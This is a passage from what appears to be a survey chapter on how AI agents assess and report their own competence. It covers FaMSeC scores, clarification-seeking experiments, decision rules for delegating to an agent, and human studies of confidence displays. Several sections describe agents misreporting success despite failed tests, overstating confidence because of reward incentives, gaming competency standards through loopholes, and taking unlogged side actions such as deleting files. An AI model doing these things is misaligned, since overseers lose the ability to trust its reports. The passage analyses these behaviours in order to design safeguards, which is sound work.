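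Even a competent agent's model may be wrong about rare events. For a transition with a true probability of 0.01, the error bound with n = 100 and δ = 0.1 is 0.015, so the agent could treat the event as impossible or as more than twice as likely as it is. The event might be an ambush on a quiet road or a command that deletes a database once in a hundred uses. The agent could have an excellent record and show no sign of the error until the event happened.

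Separate scores are still possible because engineers can observe more than behaviour. They can change the reasoning budget, ask the agent for predictions about its tools or examine the network's activations. But each method relies on an assumption. Varying the budget separates the solver from the goal only if a larger budget doesn't change the goal, and written predictions reveal the agent's model only if the agent acts on the beliefs it writes down. Experiments can check such assumptions. For example, an evaluator could tell an agent that a command deletes files and see whether both its written prediction and its choice of commands change.

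## Asking an agent for separate scores

One accurate probability is enough for a user who only wants to know whether a job will succeed. Separate scores help when the job looks likely to fail and someone has to decide what to change.

### One bad forecast, two causes

Israelsen and colleagues illustrate this on a road network with several escape routes, where a good policy gives the doughnut truck a high outcome score. They ran the same simulation with a policy from a solver that had stopped before its estimates converged. Every simulated run ended with a total reward below zero, so the outcome score was −1.

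The −1 is correct, because a truck that follows this policy will fail. But on another of Israelsen and colleagues' maps, the truck plans perfectly and still can't reach its goal without being caught, so the forecast is just as bad. They therefore advise designers to report at least the outcome and solver-quality scores together.

Outcome assessment simulates the policy that the solver produced, so a bad solver lowers the outcome score. A low outcome score is therefore evidence about the task only if solver quality is good. The solver-quality score, however, is meaningful even when the outcome score is low. On the impossible map, every solver fails alike, so the solver-quality score correctly stays near 1.

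Both scores also depend on the planner's model because they come from runs simulated in it. A model that assigns high probability to wrong predictions can leave both scores high, whereas a poor solver at least lowers the outcome score.

Improving one part of the planner can lower the score of another. Suppose the designers make the transition model more realistic by halving its time steps and road segments. Model validity should rise, but a six-move trip now takes twelve moves. With five possible actions per move, the number of action sequences grows from about 16,000 to 244 million, so the truck's solver quality will probably fall unless it gets more computing time.

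Israelsen and colleagues leave open how to summarise the five scores, but mention listing them all or reporting only the lowest. Reporting only the lowest would mislead the dispatcher in the unconverged case. The outcome score is already at its minimum there, so the job looks hopeless even though the fault lies in the solver.

### What the user wants

Israelsen and colleagues divide intent alignment into coverage (whether the agent's representation of the task includes everything relevant) and correctness (whether the preferences in that representation match the user's).

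Suppose the dispatcher doesn't want the truck to wake people at night. If the truck's states contain only the positions of the truck and the gang, no reward function can penalize night-time noise, because a street at noon and the same street at midnight are the same state. This is a gap in coverage. If the designers add the time of day but set the penalty for night-time noise too low, the truck will still drive past homes where people are sleeping, which is a gap in correctness.

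Coverage is the harder of the two to check, but Israelsen and colleagues describe how a measure of it should behave. The measure should rise when designers add a relevant state and fall when they remove one. It should stay the same when they merely redescribe the task, for example by renumbering the junctions, because countless MDPs can describe one task equally well.

A language-model agent has no MDP to inspect, but it can ask the user a question. The answer is added to the text that serves as the agent's state, so the agent can act on it immediately.

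Clarifying questions only fill gaps that the agent notices, so they are better suited to missing preferences than to considerations that nobody has mentioned. If a user orders running shoes for under $80 and the shop lists four colours, the agent can see that the request doesn't specify a colour. But if the user also needs a removable insole, and neither the request nor the shop's pages mention insoles, nothing prompts the agent to ask.

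### One number for the request, another for the action

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* tests whether a prompt can separate doubt about the request from doubt about the action. At each step, the agent writes two numbers:

- Request uncertainty is 0 if the goal allows exactly one reading, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing.
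- Action confidence is the agent's confidence that its next action will move the task forward, given how it understands the goal.

The agent writes the request uncertainty before it chooses an action. If this number is 0.5 or higher, the prompt instructs the agent to ask for clarification instead of acting. The agent also explains both numbers in words, and the explanations stay in its history for use in later steps.

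The researcher compared this prompt with two that ask for a single confidence score per step, one that drops the score after each step and one that keeps it in the history. Agents could ask for clarification under all three prompts. The experiment tested five models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B) on versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half the tasks were ambiguous. The researcher made tasks ambiguous by deleting details such as the colour from a shopping order, or by changing a household instruction to something like "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an ambiguous task, the environment revealed the full goal and the attempt continued.

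The table averages results across the five models. F1 combines the share of the agent's questions that concerned ambiguous tasks with the share of ambiguous tasks it asked about. Accuracy is the share of all tasks on which the agent correctly chose whether to ask. The last row gives the scores of an agent that always asks.

| Method | F1, WebShop | Accuracy, WebShop | F1, ALFWorld | Accuracy, ALFWorld |
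|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single confidence, dropped after each step | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| Single confidence, kept in the history | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

The separate score clearly outperformed the single scores. On ALFWorld, its F1 was 73% higher than that of agents that dropped their confidence score and 36% higher than that of agents that kept it. It had the best F1 for every model on WebShop and for four of the five on ALFWorld. The last row makes the gain look smaller, because agents distinguished ambiguous from complete instructions better than chance on ALFWorld but only at about chance on WebShop.

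The models behind the WebShop average also differed widely. GLM-4.7 made the right choice on 72% of tasks. GPT-OSS-120B asked for clarification on only a quarter of the ambiguous orders but roughly four in five of the complete ones. A complete order names more features, which makes a matching product harder to find, and the model may have mistaken that difficulty for vagueness.

Results from the original WebShop tasks, from which the researcher had removed no details, fit this explanation. For all five models, request uncertainty at the first step tended to be higher in runs that later failed than in runs that succeeded. Either some of the original orders were vague too, or the score meant to describe the request also depends on how hard the task is.

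Asking the agent to write more numbers may slightly reduce its performance. Averaged over the five models and five sets of tasks, the success rate was 28.6% with the dropped confidence figure, 27.8% with the kept one and 27.0% with two numbers. The researcher attributes the decline to a limited reasoning budget, after finding failed runs in which the agent argued at length about whether the goal was clear and then barely considered its action. The decline is small enough to be due to chance, since each average covers roughly 2,500 runs and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

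### Still overconfident

Splitting the uncertainty into separate scores did not eliminate the overconfidence noted earlier. With GPT-5.1, the calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across the three methods and five sets of tasks. Confidence was better at ranking successes above failures. On the original WebShop tasks, the AUROC of last-step confidence was between 0.70 and 0.93 for every model and method.

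The ranking was less dependable elsewhere. On REAL, a set of tasks on copies of 11 real websites, GPT-5.1's AUROC was 0.42 with the dropped confidence figure and 0.73 with two numbers. Some high values are also misleading. On ALFWorld, multiplying the confidence figures from all the steps gave GPT-5.1 an AUROC of at least 0.90 with each method, but random numbers in place of the confidence figures did about as well, because failed attempts have more steps and each extra step makes the product smaller.

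Action confidence also applies to a single step, while the outcome score applies to the whole job. Suppose a job has two steps and the agent correctly gives each an 80% chance of success. If mistakes on the two steps are independent, the whole job succeeds 64% of the time. If they always happen together, it succeeds 80% of the time, and if they never do, 60%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that calibrated steps do not guarantee a calibrated forecast for the whole run. In its measurements on four models, with runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

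Other researchers have separated doubt about the request without relying on one written number. Hou and colleagues' input clarification ensembling has a model generate several clarified versions of an ambiguous input and answer each one. Differences between the answers to different versions probably come from ambiguity in the request, while differences among answers to the same version probably come from the model's own uncertainty. Like other sampling methods, this takes a lot of computation on long tasks. Suri and colleagues instead trained a 3-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, and its accuracy at deciding when to clarify rose from 36.5% to 65.2%.

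### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians have long divided uncertainty differently, into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and which learning cannot remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and which more data can reduce. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division fails for agents that talk with their users.

They begin with conflicts that arise even in simple problems. A common formula splits the total uncertainty about an outcome y as follows:

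H(y) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ)

H is entropy, and θ stands for the candidate models the learner still considers possible. The first term, chance, is the average uncertainty that remains if we take one candidate as true. The second, ignorance, measures how much the candidates' predictions differ.

Suppose the truck's software has narrowed the gang's habits at a bridge to two equally likely candidates, always there or never there. Each candidate predicts the outcome with certainty, so the chance term is 0 and ignorance is 1 bit, the highest possible value. Other researchers measure ignorance by how many candidates remain, which makes it close to zero when only two are left. If instead every ambush rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, the formula gives only 0.28 bits of ignorance, while the other measure is at its maximum.

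Estimates of the two quantities are also closely related in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a comparison of many estimation methods in which the estimates for chance and ignorance had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. A user who received both scores would learn little more than from one.

Conversation adds a further problem, because whether doubt can be reduced depends on what the agent can do. If a user asks for "a shirt" and the agent must answer at once, studying the sentence further won't reveal the size, so the uncertainty counts as chance. If the agent can ask, one question removes it. An agent may also treat a missing fact as something it can look up, search without success, and be left with doubt it can't reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend that agents ask follow-up questions and explain what they are unsure of and what would help, though they accept that the traditional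 scores remain useful for more structured tasks such as classification.

FaMSeC avoids the dispute over definitions by sorting doubt according to where a fault might lie, which suggests a remedy in each case. The agent can ask a question if the request is vague, use more computing time if the solver is weak, and gather more data if the model is poor. FaMSeC's scores could still be as closely correlated as the estimates of chance and ignorance, especially when a language model writes all the scores.

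### Changing one thing at a time

Israelsen and colleagues' table lists hypothetical changes to the truck's task and the score that each should lower. An evaluator could use the same approach to check whether an agent's scores are separate, by changing one feature of a task and seeing whether the matching score and any that depend on it change while the others stay the same. The version below is a proposal for an agent that repairs software.

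| Change | Score that should fall | Scores that may fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a detail the user cares about from the request | Intent alignment | Outcome assessment |
| Cut the limit on tool calls from 70 to 20 | Solver quality | Outcome assessment |
| Require the repaired program to run twice as fast as well as pass its tests | Outcome assessment | Past experience, if the evaluator regrades old runs by the new standard |
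| Make the search tool leave out some files | Model validity | Solver quality and outcome assessment |

For each of 100 tasks, the agent would rate itself on all five factors, once for the original form and once for the changed form. The evaluator should request each score in a fresh conversation, because giving a low score such as 0.3 may lead the agent to lower the next one. The evaluator should also include a change that ought to have no effect, such as rewording the request without altering its meaning, to see how much the scores vary anyway. If the difference in score between the two forms has a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks, the average difference over 100 tasks has a standard error of 0.02, so an average drop of 0.06 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

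The faulty search tool test needs different timing. An agent has no reason to doubt a search tool until something contradicts it, so its scores shouldn't fall at first. The evaluator would ask for scores before and after another command lists a file that the search missed. If the model-validity score falls only after that, the agent is responding to evidence. If it never falls, the agent is ignoring the contradiction, and its outcome score may be far too high.

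If all five scores drop by similar amounts after every change, the agent probably has one general level of confidence that it reports under five names. It would be encouraging if each change mainly lowered the score it should affect, but the agent could be doing this by matching words. For example, a model that reads "you have 20 tool calls" next to a question about its problem-solving resources can lower that score because the words match. As in the earlier tests of self-knowledge, a different model can provide a check. If it predicts the same pattern from only the task description and the questions, the pattern is no evidence of self-knowledge.

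Each score should also drop by the right amount. If the tighter limit on tool calls reduces the agent's success rate from 40% to 25%, a calibrated probability of success should fall by 15 percentage points. An agent that lowers the right score only slightly has identified the kind of problem but underestimated its severity.

The unconverged truck suggests comparing two jobs that should both get a poor outcome score. In one, the agent has plenty of tool calls but must recover records that never existed. In the other, the task is easy but the agent has only three tool calls. Solver quality should be low only for the easy task, where a larger budget would help. If the agent gives both jobs the same solver-quality score, its user can't tell from that score which one is worth another attempt.

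The clarification study covers a small part of this test. It deleted details from requests, and the request score responded on some tasks. But each task appeared in only one form, so the results don't show whether action confidence stays the same when a detail is missing.

A learned policy can't write five scores, but an engineer can make similar changes and watch the signals described earlier. For example, the engineer could put two cups on a table and tell the robot to pick up "the cup". If ten sampled movements split between the two cups, the instruction is ambiguous, but if they scatter around one cup, the uncertainty is about how to grasp it. The overall spread could be equally high in both cases, so the engineer would have to look at how the movements cluster. The tool-call limit has no close equivalent in most of these policies, because they do about the same amount of computation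 for every movement.

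## From a confidence report to a decision to delegate

A dispatcher who reads a confidence report must still decide whether to send the agent, and the report is useful only if it improves that decision. Israelsen and colleagues describe an online test of this for the doughnut truck, in which 255 paid participants each authorised or cancelled 40 delivery jobs. Participants earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot when the gang caught a truck they had sent, and lost a little for each cancellation. Some saw the truck's outcome score, its solver-quality score or both, translated into words, while a control group saw neither.

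The participants who saw both scores completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust in the truck. Israelsen and colleagues consider the small increase in trust a good sign, because the task was difficult and a large increase would have suggested that any report makes people more trusting. Israelsen and Ahmed add that the reports had almost no effect on how long people took to decide.

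A report from a language-model agent would have to produce the same gain in completed jobs. The experiment shows that people can use a sound report, but not how they respond to an unsound one.

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports a study in which 155 online participants each guided a simulated robot across a grid with craters and debris. They could drive it by hand, let it drive itself or abort the task. In some tasks, the robot first simulated 100 runs and displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". With these reports, participants failed significantly less often and aborted more often. The reported effect size (Cramér's V, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one) was 0.22, but the paper's test statistic of 19.8 over 904 tasks implies about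 0.15, and either value is modest. Trust did not rise significantly.

Conlon and colleagues showed some participants randomly generated reports, to imitate a robot that judges itself badly. They left this condition out of the comparison, although it would be the closest match for a language model whose estimates hardly separate successes from failures.

### When to send the agent

In the robot experiment, for example, participants began each task with five bonus points, lost all five if the robot fell into a crater and lost three if they aborted. Aborting left two points, while letting the robot drive itself left five with probability p and none otherwise, or 5p on average. Letting it drive was therefore better when 5p was more than 2, that is, when the chance of success was above 40%.

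In general, let G be the gain from a success, L the loss from a failure and W the value of not sending the agent. Sending it is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, so the user should send it when

p > (L + W) / (G + L)

If success is worth 1, failure is worth −2 and not delegating is worth 0, a user should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above two thirds. GPT-5.2-Codex's average reported confidence on software repairs was 73%, but it succeeded on only 35% of them. A user who believed the 73% would delegate and expect to gain 0.73 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.19 per task. The true average is 0.35 − 2 × 0.65 = −0.95, so the user would lose 95 over 100 tasks instead of gaining 19.

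The chance of success needed to justify delegating rises with the loss from failure. It is 90% if a failure loses nine times what a success gains, and 99% if it loses 99 times as much. For such jobs, the decision depends on confidence values near the top of the scale. When GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions with tools, it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one loses 9, the stated confidence implies an expected gain of 0.80 per question, but the actual accuracy gives an expected loss of 0.80.

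An evaluator can apply the rule directly with FaMSeC's outcome score by measuring each rollout by its payoff and setting the standard at W. The upper partial moment minus the lower one then equals the average payoff minus W, so the score is positive exactly when the rule favors sending the agent. With the payoffs of 1 and −2, a 73% chance of success scores 0.15 and a 35% chance scores −0.58.

### When the agent writes its own report

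Israelsen and colleagues compare an overconfident machine to a person showing the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something overrate their ability. They say two features of FaMSeC help prevent this. An outside evaluator sets each competency standard, so the standard doesn't shift to suit the agent. The scores also depend on each other, so a low score for model validity casts doubt on a high outcome score.

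Israelsen and colleagues say that these features give only "limited protection", because most of the data behind the scores comes from the agent's own version of the task, which may be wrong. They also warn that designers could inadvertently build an agent that scores well on competency by exploiting loopholes, for example if its reward function happens to favour the standard.

Training could cause a similar problem in stated confidence. Suppose developers use the Brier reward described earlier to train an agent whose chance of success is 35%. The agent earns 0.77 on average if it states 35% and 0.67 if it states two thirds. If it also earns a bonus of 0.20 whenever a stated confidence of two thirds gets it the job, overstating earns 0.87. Any bonus above 0.10 makes overstating worthwhile. A reward for completed work has the same effect if the agent can earn it only by getting the job, so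 developers could create this incentive without intending to.

The US defence research agency DARPA avoided part of this conflict in its Competency-Aware Machine Learning program. According to Israelsen and colleagues, DARPA asked its research teams for ways to measure the quality of competency reports in agents that did not use those reports to improve their own performance. The measures covered whether a report includes every influence on competency, describes each one's effect correctly, and predicts competency accurately, and whether the agent then maintains the predicted level.

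A stated probability has neither of FaMSeC's protections. The agent decides for itself what "success" means, and there is no other score to check the number against. The written reasons that often come with the number can look like independent support. In an example from Kaddour and colleagues, an agent estimates a 72% chance of success before anyone has written any code, because the issue is clear and the fix follows existing patterns. Another agent raises the figure to 78% midway through the work because it thinks the diagnosis is correct. Both figures are above two thirds, but a reader can't tell from the explanations whether they are right.

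Real observations provide a better check than a second opinion from the same model. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) had a robot compute the surprise index separately for several measurements, such as its position in each direction, and take the lowest value as its model-validity score. A score below a threshold triggers a new forecast, so a surprising measurement can overturn an optimistic forecast. Taking the lowest value also makes false alarms more common. With three independent measurements and a threshold of 0.05, a correct model would trigger a new forecast on about 14% of steps.

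A deployer could do the same with the command predictions described earlier, asking a language-model agent for a new estimate whenever a prediction turns out wrong. The model would still produce the estimate, but evidence from outside the model would determine when to ask for it.

### How people respond to a confidence figure

Even an accurate report can fail if its readers ignore it or trust it too much. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), had 184 people answer 20 multiple-choice logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice came from a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles. On eight puzzles the label matched the quality of the advice, with high confidence on right answers or low confidence on wrong ones. On seven the label was reversed, and on five it was medium.

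Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers when the labels suited the advice, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. Appropriate reliance, a measure of how often people used good advice and resisted bad advice, was 0.47 with suitable labels and 0.25 with reversed ones. Low confidence on right answers also did harm. Fregosi and colleagues used a measure that is above 1 when people who started with a wrong answer reject correct advice more often than they accept it. It was 0.54 with suitable labels and 6.29 with reversed ones. An agent that underrates its work, as Claude Opus 5 usually did when rebuilding programs, could therefore lead people to reject good results.

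The 20-point gain is probably close to the most that such labels can achieve. The suitable labels separated right from wrong advice perfectly, while estimates from software agents often distinguish their successes from their failures only slightly better than chance. Every participant also saw both kinds of label in the same session, so none could learn to distrust a consistently bad adviser.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested confidence figures that a language model had actually produced. They randomly assigned 192 people to four groups and asked them eight difficult medical questions. Everyone saw the same prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, based on a number the model had stated. The third saw an uncertainty score for each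 step of the argument, and the fourth saw uncertain words marked in colour. Participants could search the web and open links to check the answers.

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The overall figure made people less confident in their own answers without making them agree with the model more often. Coloured words made them agree more often. Scores for each step made them check outside sources less, apparently because they relied on the extra detail instead. A report with five FaMSeC-style scores could also reduce checking, especially if a language model wrote all five.

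With about 48 people per group and eight questions each, the difference in accuracy between two groups has a standard error of at least about 3.6 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a gain of five points, though it would probably have detected a gain as large as the one from the perfect labels. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions' difficulty may explain the lack of improvement.

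People also weigh a report against their confidence in themselves. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in their own judgment. The coefficient for self-confidence was −1.08 (standard error 0.32). If the model is logistic, as is usual for yes-or-no choices, each extra point of self-confidence cuts the odds of delegating to about a third. The same report can therefore lead two dispatchers to opposite decisions about the same job. Software that applies the delegation rule would make the same decision for both, but that decision would be only as good as the probability the software receives.

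### When the agent reports success

Agents often finish a job by announcing that it is done. The announcement works like a stated confidence of 100%, and its value depends on how often the agent makes it after a failure. Let q be the agent's success rate, a the share of successes that it reports as successes, and m the share of failures that it also reports as successes. The chance that a reported success is real is

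qa / (qa + (1 − q)m)

If an agent succeeds 35% of the time and reports every success, more than two thirds of its reported successes are real only if it reports success on fewer than 27% of its failures. Models judging finished patches are far from this standard. In the reviewer test described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted about 92% of the correct patches and 77% of the wrong ones. If an agent with a 35% success rate reported its own results at those rates, only 39% of its reported successes would be real. At the rates for GPT-6 Astra, which accepted 42% of the correct patches and 40% of the wrong ones, the figure would be 36%.

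An agent may report success because it wrongly believes its patch works, or despite a failed test in its own log. The user sees the same report in both cases, but the remedies differ. More thorough tests can catch a mistaken belief. A program can catch a report that contradicts the log by comparing the final message with the last test result, without querying the agent. Recalibration is a poor remedy for misreporting because the next model update may change how often the agent misreports.

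A truthful report about the code can omit what the agent did while writing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the finished code. For example, a patch can pass every test even though the agent deleted a file elsewhere or changed a setting on the machine. The deployer therefore has to check the action log as well as the patch.

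### Protections that a deployer can add

The easiest protection to add is a standard for success. The deployer can ask for the chance that the program passes a named set of tests and answers within 60 seconds, rather than just the chance of success. Asking about several standards also lets the deployer check the agent's estimates for contradictions, since the chance of answering within 30 seconds can't be higher than the chance of answering within 60. Consistent estimates can still all be too high. Israelsen and colleagues note that finding evaluators who know enough to set a fair standard could be a major undertaking.

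When an agent's stated confidence is too high, a threshold chosen from recorded results can replace the two-thirds rule. The table shows a made-up record of 100 jobs by an agent that succeeds on 35. A success is again worth 1 and a failure −2.

| Stated confidence | Jobs | Successes | Total payoff if sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 20 | 16 | +8 |
| 70% to 89% | 50 | 15 | −55 |
| Below 70% | 30 | 4 | −48 |

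A user who takes the stated figures at face value sends the first two groups and loses 47, while one who sends only jobs at 90% or more gains 8. However, 16 successes in 20 jobs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 60%, at which each job would lose 0.20 on average. If the true rate is 80%, it would take about 40 jobs above the threshold, and so a record of about 200 jobs, to be reasonably sure that the rate exceeds two thirds. The deployer should also test the threshold on jobs that were not used to choose it, because the best threshold on one record will usually do worse on the next.

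The threshold is valid only for the exact wording of the question that produced the confidence figures. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), asking about the same answer in equivalent ways changed the confidence scores enough to alter decisions based on a threshold. The paper recommends using confidence to decide which answers need outside verification.

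Thresholds work better when the agent has learned to rank its chances of success. But even a 4.3-fold improvement, which Hathidara's trained agent achieved on its most confident steps, would raise a success rate above two thirds only if the average were already above 15%. That improvement also applies to single steps, while a deployer decides whether to delegate whole jobs.

An independent check evaluates the work itself. An experiment by Suvarna and colleagues, in which models chose among 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task, gives a rough idea of the gain. With the payoffs used here, the average result per task is −0.74 for a random attempt, −0.38 when Qwen3.5-9B chooses and −0.05 when the larger GLM-5.2 chooses. With GLM-5.2, the user almost breaks even, before counting the cost of 32 attempts.

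The remaining option is to have a person review some of the agent's work. Suppose a reviewer costs 0.2 per job, catches every failure before it does harm and accepts all correct work. Using the agent with review is then worth p − 0.2 on average, compared with 3p − 2 without review. Review is the better choice when the chance of success is between 20% and 90%. Above 90% the agent can work unreviewed, and below 20% it isn't worth using.

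For an agent that succeeds 35% of the time, reviewing every job turns an average loss of 0.95 into a gain of 0.15. In the made-up record, reviewing all 100 jobs gains 15, and dropping the 30 jobs with the lowest confidence raises this to 17. Confidence therefore adds only 2, and the rest comes from review. If the reviewer misses more than about 11% of the failures, reviewing every job produces an average loss.

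Experienced users doubt that they could meet this standard. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two others wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites earlier work in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes relied on passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

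In the medical experiment, the scores for each step led people to check outside sources less. A deployer could therefore use the agent's confidence to choose which jobs a person reviews, but hide it from the reviewer until they have reached a verdict.
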